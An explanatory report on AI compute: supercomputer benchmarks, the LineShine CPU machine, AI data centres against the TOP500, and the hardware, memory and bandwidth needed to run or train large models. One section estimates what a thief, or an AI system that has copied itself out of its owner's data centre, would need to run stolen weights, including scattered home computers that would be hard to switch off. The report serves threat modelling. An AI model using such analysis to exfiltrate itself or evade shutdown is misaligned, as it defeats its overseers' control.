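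1. It starts with x = 0.33 and checks the answer in full precision. Since 3×0.33 = 0.99, the error is 0.01.
2. It multiplies the error by its rough 0.33 and adds the result, 0.0033, to x. Now x = 0.3333 and the error is 0.0001.
3. It does the same again and gets x = 0.333333.

Each round adds two correct digits, even though the machine never calculates 1/3 more accurately than 0.33. In HPL-MxP, the equivalent of 0.33 is a pair of triangular matrices that the computer derives from the original matrix in low precision. For a system of n equations, deriving them takes about ⅔n³ operations, while each round of repair takes about 4n². For a system as large as LineShine's, deriving the matrices takes about six million times as many operations as one round of repair.

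The HPL-MxP score is also ⅔n³ divided by the running time, so a machine that scores four times as high on HPL-MxP as on HPL solved a system of the same size four times as fast. HPL-MxP is a better guide than HPL to how a supercomputer would perform at AI, though it still leaves out much of what happens in training.

### LineShine, a supercomputer without GPUs

LineShine comes much closer than El Capitan to testing general hardware against accelerators. It took first place on the list in June 2026 and kept it in November. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that it was the first listed machine to exceed two exaFLOP/s using only CPUs.

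This table covers the five machines that have reached one exaFLOP/s on HPL. The HPL scores and power figures come from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), and the HPL-MxP scores and gains come from Dongarra's talk. The last column is approximate because it divides the HPL-MxP score by the power drawn in the HPL run.

| Machine | Main processors | HPL (exaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) | Gain | Power (MW) | HPL-MxP per MW |
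|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | LX2 CPUs | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 42.2 | 0.19 |
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 29.7 | 0.56 |
| Frontier | AMD MI250X GPUs | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 24.6 | 0.46 |
| Aurora | Intel Max GPUs | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 38.7 | 0.30 |
| JUPITER | Nvidia GH200 | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 0.50 |

El Capitan's gain uses its earlier HPL score of 1.742, from a run on the same number of processors as its HPL-MxP run.

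LineShine has no GPUs, but in 64-bit arithmetic it is still energy-efficient. It does 52 billion operations per second per watt, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan and 26 billion for Aurora, which both use GPUs. When the benchmark allows 16-bit arithmetic, El Capitan does about three times as many operations per second per watt as LineShine.

JUPITER, a German supercomputer, has almost the same HPL-MxP score as LineShine. It has 23,536 superchips, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026). Each superchip combines a CPU with an Nvidia Hopper GPU, the same generation as the H100. LineShine has about 45,000 processors, so JUPITER reaches nearly the same mixed-precision speed with about half as many processors and three eighths of the power. In 64-bit arithmetic, one LineShine processor is slightly faster than one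 JUPITER superchip.

The gain from HPL to HPL-MxP can be misleading by itself. CHIE-4, a Japanese machine with Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, has a gain of 24.4, by far the largest in the top ten, partly because B200s are slow at 64-bit arithmetic for their size. A chip with hardly any 64-bit units would have an enormous gain without being any better at AI, so the score per processor or per watt is more useful.

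LineShine achieved 72% of its 16-bit peak of about 11 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, while El Capitan achieved 38% of its own. As a result, El Capitan was only 2.1 times as fast as LineShine on the benchmark, although its 16-bit peak is four times as high.

### Is the LX2 really general hardware?

The LX2 is a CPU in the sense that it runs the operating system and ordinary programs without a separate accelerator, but a lot of its design comes from AI chips. Each of its 304 cores has a unit for matrix arithmetic, which Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) describes as AI acceleration built into the processor. The chip also has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory.

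| | LX2 CPU | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at 64 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 60 | 67 |
| Peak at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 241 | 989 |
| Peak for 8-bit integers (trillion operations/s) | 960 | 1,979 |
| Fast memory (GB) | 32 | 80 |
| Bandwidth of that memory (trillion bytes/s) | 4 | 3.35 |
| Power (watts) | 690 | About 700 |

The LX2 and the H100 have similar power, memory bandwidth and 64-bit speed. At 16 bits, the H100 is four times as fast because Nvidia gave much more of the chip to low-precision matrix units. Manufacturing may also explain some of the difference, but LineShine's builders haven't disclosed who makes the LX2 or on what process.

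LineShine is therefore good evidence that a CPU with matrix units and fast memory can come within a factor of about four of an H100 on 16-bit arithmetic. But someone who gained control of the servers in an ordinary company's data centre couldn't expect the same performance from each CPU. A server CPU with twelve channels of DDR5 has about a seventh of the LX2's memory bandwidth, and many server CPUs have no matrix units.

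### Training AI models on supercomputers

LineShine does much worse on a real AI workload than on HPL-MxP. The Tom's Hardware article *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* reports that researchers used LineShine to train a 6.3-billion-weight model that compresses satellite images. Training ran at 1.54 exaFLOP/s on 40,960 processors, about 15% of their 16-bit peak, and reached 2.16 exaFLOP/s at its fastest.

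If H100s achieve 40% of their peak in training, the rate Dean assumes for large runs, about 3,900 of them would match that speed. Each H100 would then be as fast as ten or eleven LX2s. On HPL-MxP, JUPITER was only about twice as fast per processor.

Part of this gap probably comes from memory and software. The LX2's fast memory is small, so programs must keep moving data between it and the slower DDR5, and the developers had to write special software to keep the matrix units busy. Hardly anyone else programs this chip, whereas thousands of engineers have spent years tuning software for Nvidia's. The satellite model may also be harder to run efficiently than a language model, so 15% may not be the best LineShine can do.

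*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes another large training project on LineShine, for models that predict the forces between atoms. Dongarra's report lists many more uses, including climate forecasting, drug discovery and a simulation of 86 billion neurons, but no large language model. Some of these combine AI with conventional simulation. In a global climate simulation, for example, neural networks replaced some of the physics calculations and reduced the computing required by 62%.

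Researchers trained language models on another supercomputer, Frontier, in 2023, and a Japanese project produced Fugaku-LLM in 2024 on Fugaku, which has only CPUs. Fugaku's older CPUs are even further behind AI chips. Fugaku scores 2.0 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP at 29.9 megawatts, while about 5,900 of JUPITER's superchips would match that score at about 4 megawatts.

Apertus, a Swiss language model from 2025, was trained on Alps, a supercomputer that uses the same Nvidia superchips as JUPITER. A supercomputer like Alps is mostly a set of AI accelerators in a public research centre, and there is no obvious reason for its hardware to train a model more slowly than the same chips in a company's data centre.

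However, good hardware doesn't guarantee high utilisation. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough estimate of utilisation. Researchers trained Lucie, which has about 7 billion weights, on about 2.3 trillion tokens of text, including repeats, using the H100s in France's Jean Zay supercomputer. The project used 574,564 GPU-hours over three months.

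Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two on the way forward and four on the way back, so the total for Lucie is

6 × 7 billion × 2.3 trillion ≈ 9.7×10²² operations

Dividing the estimated number of operations by the GPU-hours gives about 47 trillion operations per second for each H100, or 5% of its 16-bit peak. At 40% of peak, the same training would have taken about 68,000 GPU-hours. The estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic, and the GPU-hours may include tests and restarts, so the final run was probably more efficient than 5%. But the chips were ordinary H100s, so the low figure must come mainly from the software or from how the project used its time.

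### Supercomputers and the largest AI sites

The biggest AI data centres have far more low-precision computing power than any supercomputer on the Top500 list. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), Epoch AI put the two largest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at a combined 2,120,369 H100-equivalents in November 2026.

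At its 8-bit peak, El Capitan equals about 44,000 H100-equivalents, so the two sites together equal about 48 El Capitans, or 24 each on average. Google's ratio is, by coincidence, about right for a whole site of this size. Unlike a pod, however, a site is not necessarily one machine. A site with a million H100-equivalents may contain many separate clusters, some serving users and others training models.

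Comparing these sites with the whole TOP500 is much harder. All 500 machines on the November list together score 19.57 exaFLOP/s on HPL, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026). Two million H100-equivalents have an 8-bit peak of about 4,200 exaFLOP/s, but dividing that by 19.57 would repeat Google's mistake of comparing an 8-bit peak with a score measured in 64-bit arithmetic.

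Converting H100-equivalents into 64-bit speed also requires knowing which chips the sites contain. An H100-equivalent is a measure of low-precision performance, and newer chips have much less 64-bit hardware relative to their low-precision performance. The next table shows the 64-bit speed that 2.12 million H100-equivalents would have if they all came from one type of Nvidia chip. It uses the peak speeds in Dongarra's talk and converts H100-equivalents into chips by their 16-bit speed.

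| Type of chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips needed | Peak at 64 bits per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Total 64-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 2.12 million | 67 | 142 |
| Blackwell B200 | 2.3 | 930,000 | 40 | 37 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 520,000 | 33 | 17 |

The same quantity of AI computing power could therefore have a 64-bit peak about seven times the TOP500's total HPL score, or slightly below it. Its HPL score would be lower than its peak in either case, since even JUPITER achieves only 82% of its peak.

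Converting HPL scores to 8-bit performance is more informative, though also rough. If every machine on the list had the same ratio of 8-bit peak to HPL score as El Capitan, the 500 machines would together equal about 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the computing power of the two AI sites. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because CPU-only machines such as LineShine have a lower ratio and machines with B200s have a much higher one.

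Press reports are inconsistent about the total capacity of all AI sites. ITPro gives 15.8 million H100-equivalents for the 96 sites that Epoch tracks, while Tom's Hardware attributes to Epoch a worldwide total of more than 15 million. Either way, the two largest sites hold only about a seventh of the total.

The Chinese government uses another measure, "intelligent computing capacity." Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) quotes an official who put the country's total at 2,592 exaFLOP/s at the end of September 2026. The state-run newspaper doesn't give the precision. The total equals about 2.6 million H100s if it was measured at 16 bits, or half as many if at 8 bits.

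The TOP500 has always been an incomplete list of the world's largest computers because owners choose whether to submit a score. xAI's original Colossus had 100,000 H100s and a 64-bit peak of about 6 exaFLOP/s, more than twice El Capitan's, but it didn't appear on the list. An AI company has little reason to take its machine out of use for a benchmark of 64-bit arithmetic, which its models don't need. A system may also lack the network or reliability to score well. Microsoft did submit a score for Eagle, its H100 cloud system, which ranks seventh.

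The list has become less representative as AI companies have bought more of the available hardware. Only 27 new machines joined it in November 2026, the fewest since the ranking began, and its total score had risen by 4.4% in six months. Epoch estimates that the AI computing power added each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year.

### Can AI chips do scientific work?

Since AI companies own most of the new hardware, it matters to scientists whether AI chips can also run their simulations. Nvidia's GPUs used to be excellent at both jobs, but the company has been reducing their 64-bit speed. These are the peak figures from Dongarra's talk:

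| | H200 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit matrix arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 67 | 40 | 33 |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit integer arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 1,979 | 4,500 | 250 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | 4.8 | 8 | 22 |

An H200 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64 bits. For Rubin the ratio is about 120.

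Scientists can't simply switch their programs to 16-bit arithmetic. Buntz (2025), in *Hold your exaflops! Why comparing AI clusters to supercomputers is bananas*, tried several calculations on an Nvidia A100. Matrix multiplication was about 15 times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, and the loss of accuracy was perhaps acceptable. But when he used FP16 to add up millions of numbers, the result was meaningless. FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,000, and a large sum can easily exceed that limit.

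Iterative refinement is one way around the problem. In tests that Dongarra presents, it solved dense systems of equations on a B200 more than eight times as fast as ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and used less than an eighth of the energy. The method needs about 50% more memory, because the computer has to keep both the original matrix and a low-precision copy. It can also fail on problems where a small change in the input causes a large change in the answer.

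Emulation is more general. The computer splits each long number into short slices, multiplies the slices on its low-precision units and adds up the results. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 using only two-digit multiplications, for example, it would calculate

(12×56)×10,000 + (12×78 + 34×56)×100 + 34×78 = 7,006,652

This takes four small multiplications instead of one large one, and the answer is exact. The Ozaki scheme does the same for whole matrices. It cuts the numbers into 8-bit slices and multiplies them on integer matrix units, which add the products in 32 bits without rounding.

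Whether emulation is worthwhile depends on the chip. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, so it needs about seven slices, and multiplying two such numbers takes up to 49 small multiplications. Leaving out the products too small to matter reduces this to about 28. A B200 could then do at most about 160 trillion emulated operations per second (4,500 trillion divided by 28), four times its native speed. For an H200 the limit is about 71 trillion, barely more than the 67 trillion it can do natively. These limits ignore the time spent splitting the numbers and combining the results.

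On Rubin, this version of the scheme would be slower than native arithmetic, because Nvidia has cut the chip's 8-bit integer speed to 250 trillion operations per second. Programmers would have to use the chip's floating-point units instead. In Dongarra's 32-bit example, each number splits into three BF16 slices, so nine BF16 multiplications replace one 32-bit multiplication, which limits Rubin to about 440 trillion emulated operations per second. Emulating 64-bit arithmetic this way is harder, because floating-point units round their sums and the errors can build up.

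For many simulations, though, 64-bit arithmetic speed isn't the main limit. Climate models and similar programs mostly work with sparse matrices, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and they do very little arithmetic for each number they read. A second supercomputer benchmark, HPCG, tests this kind of work. LineShine leads it with 0.022 exaFLOP/s, which is 0.8% of its peak, and El Capitan reaches 0.6% of its own peak.

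AI chips do comparatively well on HPCG because their memory is so fast. CHIE-4, the machine with B200s, has less than a third of the HPL score of Switzerland's Alps but a slightly higher HPCG score. Rubin should do better still. A typical sparse calculation reads an 8-byte number and a 4-byte index for every multiplication and addition, or about six bytes per operation. At that rate, memory bandwidth limits an H200 to 0.8 trillion operations per second and Rubin to 3.7 trillion. Both limits are far below the chips' 64-bit peaks, so Rubin could run such a simulation more than four times as fast as the H200, even though it has only half the H200's 64-bit matrix speed.

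## What hardware could run a stolen model?

A single desktop computer can run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, at about 20 tokens per second for one user. Running a much larger model, or serving many users, takes several such machines or a data-centre server.

A stolen model is a very large file of weights. To run it, a computer must hold the weights in memory and read them fast enough to produce text at a useful speed. The same requirements apply to a thief and to an AI system that has copied itself out of its owner's data centre. Leading AI companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so most examples here are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

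### Do the weights fit in memory?

The first test is a multiplication:

memory for the weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, DeepSeek-R1 needs about 336 GB of memory. That fits in a Mac Studio, a small desktop computer that Apple sold with its M3 Ultra chip and up to 512 GB of memory shared by the CPU and GPU. A gaming card has only 24 or 32 GB of its own. Mistral Large 4, a larger open-weight model, needs 525 GB at the same precision if it has 1.05 trillion weights, which is too much for the Mac.

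Real files are bigger than this because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and keep some weights at higher precision. Hardware Corner puts a common 4-bit version of DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model at about 405 GB, or 4.8 bits per weight. At the same rate, the 1.05-trillion-weight model would take up more than 600 GB.

The key-value cache also takes up memory. A user on DEV Community loaded DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size as R1, on a 512 GB Mac and measured 83 GB of cache for 16,000 tokens of context and 165 GB for 32,000. With the weights included, the 16,000-token context just fits at about 490 GB, but the 32,000-token context would need about 570 GB. The software probably stored the cache without DeepSeek's compression, so software that uses it could fit much longer contexts.

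A thief who steals 16-bit weights can compress them without much computing power. Patel and Singh describe a method that reduces a 175-billion-weight model to three or four bits per weight in a few GPU-hours.

Outsiders can only guess the sizes of the best closed models. Patel and Singh cite an unconfirmed report that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, has about 1.8 trillion weights. Dean assumes the equivalent of 10 trillion weights for a leading model in early 2027. The next table shows the minimum number of machines needed for each size at exactly 4 bits per weight, not counting memory for the cache.

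| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | 512 GB Macs | Servers with eight B200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4, as reported | 1.8 trillion | 900 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Dean's assumed 2027 model | 10 trillion | 5,000 GB | 10 | 4 |

Several Macs can work together if they are in the same room. Willison's *Run DeepSeek R1 or V3 with MLX Distributed* gives a total price of $16,797 for three 192 GB Macs that could run R1 together. Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* describes a cluster with enough memory to hold a model of GPT-4's reported size.

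A computer without enough memory to hold the model can still run it by reading weights from its drive, but very slowly. R1 uses 18.5 GB of weights for each token, so a drive that reads 7 GB per second would take 2.6 seconds per token.

### How fast could one user run it?

For one user, memory bandwidth sets the limit, as in the roofline model:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

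DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. All the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones, but the chip reads just 18.5 GB per token. This suits a Mac, which has a lot of memory but less bandwidth than a data-centre GPU.

| Machine | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Limit for one user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
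| Server CPU with 12 DDR5 channels | 576 | 31 |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 819 | 44 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 1,200 | 65 |
| One H100's bandwidth | 3,350 | 181 |
| Eight H100s reading at the same time | 26,800 | 1,450 |

The CPU server needs enough memory modules but no AI accelerator, and its speed limit is 70% of the M3 Ultra's. Its actual speed could fall further below that limit, since many server CPUs have no matrix units.

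In tests, the M3 Ultra reached about half its limit. Hardware Corner reports just over 20 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits. *Apple's new M3 Ultra runs DeepSeek R1 with 671B parameters* (TweakTown) reports that the machine draws less than 200 watts, which would be unlikely to stand out on an electricity bill.

Eight H100s can hold the model, but they reach 1,450 tokens per second only if they split every layer among themselves and exchange results instantly. In practice, the exchanges take time at every layer. It is simpler to give each GPU a block of consecutive layers, but then only one GPU works at a time for a single user, and the limit falls to 181 tokens per second. The hardware site KOCPC describes a video in which an M3 Ultra generated text for one user faster than eight of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs. This is a weak source, but the result is plausible if the software ran the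 A100s one after another.

The Mac is much worse at reading long prompts, because that depends on arithmetic speed. In another Hardware Corner test, the M3 Ultra took 14.8 minutes to read a prompt of 8,001 tokens and then generated only 6.2 tokens per second. Reading each token takes about 74 billion operations (two per weight used), so the whole prompt takes about 590 trillion. At the 26 trillion operations per second that Willison cites for the M3 Ultra, this would take 23 seconds, so the software was about 40 times slower than the chip's rated speed allows.

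Some of this gap has probably closed already. Apple (2026) claims that the M5 Ultra, which it announced in August, processes prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra. Users can also combine machines. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small computer, has nearly four times the M3 Ultra's arithmetic speed but a third of its bandwidth. Willison describes a set-up in which the Spark processes the prompt and sends the cache to a Mac, which generates the answer.

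### Why the gap grows with many users

An H100 server's main advantage over a Mac is its arithmetic speed, which a single user can't use. When 256 people use DeepSeek-R1 at once, their requests together need nearly all the model's experts, so the machine has to read all 336 GB of weights on each pass. Eight H100s can do that about 80 times per second, and each pass produces one token for every user, for a total of about 20,000 tokens per second. The arithmetic units are still idle most of the time, so the server could handle more users if it had enough memory for their caches.

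The M3 Ultra reaches its arithmetic limit much sooner. It can perform 26 trillion operations per second, and each token takes 74 billion, so it can't produce more than 350 tokens per second in total, however many users it has. With 256 users, each would get at most 1.4 tokens per second.

With 256 users, the H100 server therefore produces nearly 60 times as much text as the Mac, and with more than a thousand users the ratio could approach 300. For one user, the server produces at most 33 times as much, or about four times as much if the GPUs take turns. All these ratios are between upper limits, so the measured ratios could differ a lot.

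KOCPC's M3 Ultra Mac cost 74,249 yuan, or about $10,000. Dean puts the cost of owning an H100 at $40,000, so the eight-GPU server costs about 32 times as much as the Mac. The Mac gives at least as much speed per dollar to a thief who wants to run one copy of the model, but the server gives up to nine times as much output per dollar to one who wants to run thousands.

The owner of the hardware can also run more copies of a model by running each one more slowly. In Dean's forecast for 2027, a thousand future inference chips could run 440,000 copies of his 10-trillion-weight model at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The 440,000 slower copies would produce about 15 times as many tokens in total.

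Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running a model at scale still takes specialised hardware that most people can't afford. The same is true of stolen weights. A thief could run the model on a Mac, but not at the scale of the data centre it came from.

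### Splitting a model across home computers

Someone without a large machine could split the model across many small ones. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-R1 needs at least 14 gaming cards with 24 GB each, which leaves no space for the cache. Each card holds a block of consecutive layers, runs them and sends its results to the next card. If the cards are in different homes and each transfer takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes

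14 × 50 ms = 0.7 seconds

The last transfer carries the new token back to the first card, which can't start on the next token until it arrives. If each card reads a trillion bytes per second, reading the weights adds only about 0.02 seconds, so faster cards would barely help.

More internet bandwidth wouldn't help much either, because the cards exchange very little data for one user, and the problem is the delay before that data arrives. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) calculates that one token's intermediate results take up 24 kilobytes in a model the size of GPT-3. A 100-megabit-per-second connection sends that in two milliseconds.

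That study tested Petals, a system that runs models on volunteers' GPUs, with BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights:

| Hardware | Network | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 A100s | Direct links between the GPUs | 0.41 |
| 3 servers with one A100 each | 100 Mbit/s, round trip under 5 ms | 0.60 |
| The same | 100 Mbit/s, round trip of 100 ms | 0.81 |
| 12 mixed servers | 100 Mbit/s, round trip under 5 ms | 0.81 |
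| The same | 100 Mbit/s, round trip of 100 ms | 1.75 |
| 14 mixed servers | Real-world connections | 1.20 |

A round trip of 100 milliseconds means about 50 in each direction. With three servers, the longer round trip added 0.21 seconds per token, close to the 0.20 expected from four transfers. With 12 servers, it added 0.95 seconds, well above the 0.65 expected from 13 transfers. The estimate of 0.7 seconds for DeepSeek-R1 is therefore probably too low, at least for home connections with delays this long.

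Home computers also switch off without warning, and the part of the key-value cache stored on each one is then lost. Petals keeps a copy of everything it sends to each server on the user's own machine, so a replacement server can rebuild the lost part. In a test with a smaller model, where 1% of transfers failed, Petals still generated about two tokens per second at a length of 1,024 tokens. A system that started again after every failure didn't finish within an hour.

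Newer systems mostly improve total output. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes BloomBee, which compresses the data and lets each GPU start on another group of requests while it waits for the network. With three RTX 5090s and links of only 20 megabits per second, BloomBee produced 67 tokens per second from a 30-billion-weight model, 1.76 times as many as Petals. But it was handling 32 requests at once, so each got only about two tokens per second. Chen and colleagues intend it for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents.

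In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reduce the delay by using as few machines as possible for each copy of the model. They ran a 32-billion-weight model on seven gaming cards in separate data centres, with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds. The cards have 208 GB of memory in total, too little for DeepSeek-R1 even at 4 bits per weight.

Speculative decoding, in which the large model checks several predicted tokens in one pass, could help a single user more. Ignoring the time for computation, Chen and colleagues' formula means that it saves time on a slow network when

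B × (N − a) × D / S < (a − 1) × t

Here B is the number of requests in the batch, N is the number of predicted tokens sent for checking, a is the average number of tokens gained per pass, D is the data per token, S is the connection speed and t is the delay per transfer. Suppose the system sends eight predictions and gains three tokens per pass, with 24 kilobytes of data per token, over a 100-megabit-per-second connection with a 50-millisecond delay. For one user, the extra data adds about 10 milliseconds per transfer and the method saves 100 milliseconds. For a batch of 32, the extra data adds more than 300 milliseconds, so the method slows generation down. This fits the tests by Chen and colleagues, in which BloomBee used speculation only on a fast data-centre network.

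With these numbers, the 14-card chain would take about 0.3 seconds per token instead of 0.7, but a single M3 Ultra would still be about six times as fast.

### Why delay hurts an AI agent

A person chatting with a model might tolerate one or two tokens per second. An AI agent often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it acts, then reads the result and reasons again. A task with 30 steps and 10,000 tokens of reasoning per step would require 300,000 tokens in total.

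| Hardware | Tokens per second | Time to generate the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 14 home computers, 50 ms per transfer | 1.4 | 58 hours |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 20 | 4.2 hours |
| Eight H100s taking turns, at their limit | 181 | 28 minutes |

The table leaves out the time to read tool outputs and the slowdown from long contexts, which would hurt the Mac in particular.

More home computers wouldn't make this agent finish sooner. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) explains that in training, small batches can keep every machine in a chain busy, but in generation each token depends on the one before it. Extra machines can run other agents at the same time, which helps with work that divides into many short tasks, such as writing thousands of fraudulent emails. It helps much less with a long attempt to break into a computer system, where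 each step depends on what the agent learned from the last one and the defenders may respond within hours.

A scattered network may still be worthwhile for an operation that can wait several days, and it would be hard to switch off because it has no central machine. A few large machines in one room are much faster, though. EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* reports 5.4 tokens per second from eight connected Mac Minis, nearly four times the estimate for the 14 home computers. Apple claims that four Mac Studios connected by cable run inference up to three times as fast as one.

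### Moving a model from TPUs to GPUs

A model that a company trained and runs on TPUs can also run on other chips. Its weights are ordinary numbers, and multiplying a token by the same matrix gives the same result on any chip, apart from small rounding differences. Dettmers estimated that GPUs would run Google's BERT about as fast as TPUs. Google's engineers moved a model in the other direction when they adapted Qwen3.5 to run on Ironwood, a TPU.

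The thief needs more than the weights, because the file doesn't specify every step of the calculation, such as how the model keeps track of word order or chooses experts for each token. If the thief also stole the model's code, a programmer can rewrite the parts that work only on TPUs. Without the code, the programmer can infer much of the design from the names and shapes of the matrices, but has to work out the rest by trial and error. The programmer can easily tell when the result is right, because a model with a serious mistake in its calculations usually produces nonsense.

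The thief may also need to convert the weights, because the company might have split them across hundreds of chips or stored them in a format that the thief's GPUs can't use directly. Converting 4-bit weights to 16 bits would quadruple the memory they need, so the thief would look for another compact format.

The first working version would probably be slow because it would lack the company's tuned code. Still, porting a model would probably take an experienced team only weeks and be much easier than stealing the weights. Companies that already run their models on several kinds of chip may have a GPU version that the thief could take.

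### What is a stolen chip worth?

If someone stole TPU chips rather than model weights, the chips would be much less useful than they are in Google's data centers. On paper, one Ironwood TPU equals about 2.3 H100s, but it depends on Google's servers, cooling, network and software, all of which the thief would have to replace. Even then, a single chip would lack the pod's fast interconnect, which is one of the TPU's main strengths.

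A stolen GPU can go into equipment that many companies sell. Some versions of the H100 fit a standard slot in an ordinary server, while others need a special board. Nvidia's software is easy to download, and thousands of engineers know how to use it. A thief can also sell a GPU they don't need, whereas few people could use a single TPU.

A complete TPU server would be worth more than a loose chip, and the gap may narrow now that Google sells whole systems to other companies. The gap also mostly disappears if the attacker takes over a cloud account instead of the hardware, because the TPUs stay in their pod with their software running and the attacker can use them as a customer would.

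### Could a small model do the same job?

A thief may not need any of this hardware if a model that fits on a laptop is good enough. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and other skills fell about tenfold in a year.

Puri, a researcher at RAND, also used real cases to estimate the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns. Nearly all could run on consumer hardware. Ten of Nvidia's old V100 GPUs, which sell second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total, would provide more computing power than the highest estimate for any campaign.

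Applying the tenfold trend to DeepSeek-R1 probably stretches it too far, because the best model in Puri's data scored only 52%, so the data cover models well below today's frontier. If the trend did hold, a model with 67 billion weights would match R1 after one year and one with 6.7 billion would match it after two. At 4 bits, the first would need two gaming cards and the second would fit on a phone. However, developers may tune small models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally useful for real work. Puri acknowledges this problem. He also acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models with fewer than 30 billion weights can carry out the campaigns he studied.

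The argument is still convincing for many crimes, because writing a persuasive email doesn't require a frontier model, but it applies less to model theft. Someone who needs only a small model can download one legally, so the reason to steal a closed model is to get abilities that small models don't have yet. Small models may catch up within a year or two, but until then the thief needs enough memory and bandwidth to run the large one.

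A thief could also train a smaller model to imitate the stolen one, a method called distillation, though this takes extra computing power and the smaller model is usually less capable. Dean expects AI companies to use distillation and better algorithms to shrink their most capable models from the equivalent of 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027. That forecast depends on AI systems automating much of AI research. Even the smaller model would need 1,000 GB at 4 bits per weight. Two M5 Ultra Macs could barely hold it, and they would generate only about one token per second if they worked one after the other.

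## Can scattered computers train a large model?

Scattered computers have trained language models with up to 72 billion weights over the internet. The 72-billion-weight run used data-centre GPUs at many sites, but only about a thousandth of the computing power that went into the largest models. The largest documented run on mostly home computers used about a fifteenth as much computing power as the 72-billion-weight run.

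Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates machines at several sites, and "decentralised" when independent contributors supply the machines. The two kinds of training share some methods, but a company with its own data centres can buy much faster connections than volunteers have.

### Why the usual method fails

Companies normally speed up training with data parallelism, in which several groups of GPUs, called nodes, each hold a full copy of the model. Each node processes a different part of a batch of text and computes an update, which consists of one number per weight, the amount by which that weight should change. Before starting the next batch, the nodes average their updates and apply the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

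Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over a typical home upload connection of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). The example is DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights and 32 bits for each number in the update. Every node has to send and receive, which doubles the traffic:

671 billion × 32 bits × 2 / 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

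DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which takes about 235,000 updates:

235,000 × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days, or about 5,000 years

A faster connection shortens the exchanges only in proportion to its speed, so they would still take about 300 years at 1,000 Mbps. If each exchange must finish within ten minutes, a 60 Mbps connection limits the model to about 600 million weights.

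Unreliable machines are another problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even in a data centre (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). When one machine disappears, standard training software stops the whole run and restarts it from the last saved copy, so the run hardly advances if volunteers leave every few minutes. Firewalls and incompatible software also get in the way when the GPUs belong to different institutions, according to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026).

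### Exchanging updates less often

The simplest remedy is to let each node train alone for a while, as in DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 on two nodes. After 100 steps on different text, it is 0.80 on the first node and 0.90 on the second. In the simplest version of the method, the nodes average the two changes, −0.20 and −0.10, and both continue from 0.85, having exchanged one update instead of 100.

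Douillard and colleagues found that nodes could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. That would cut the 5,000 years to about 10.

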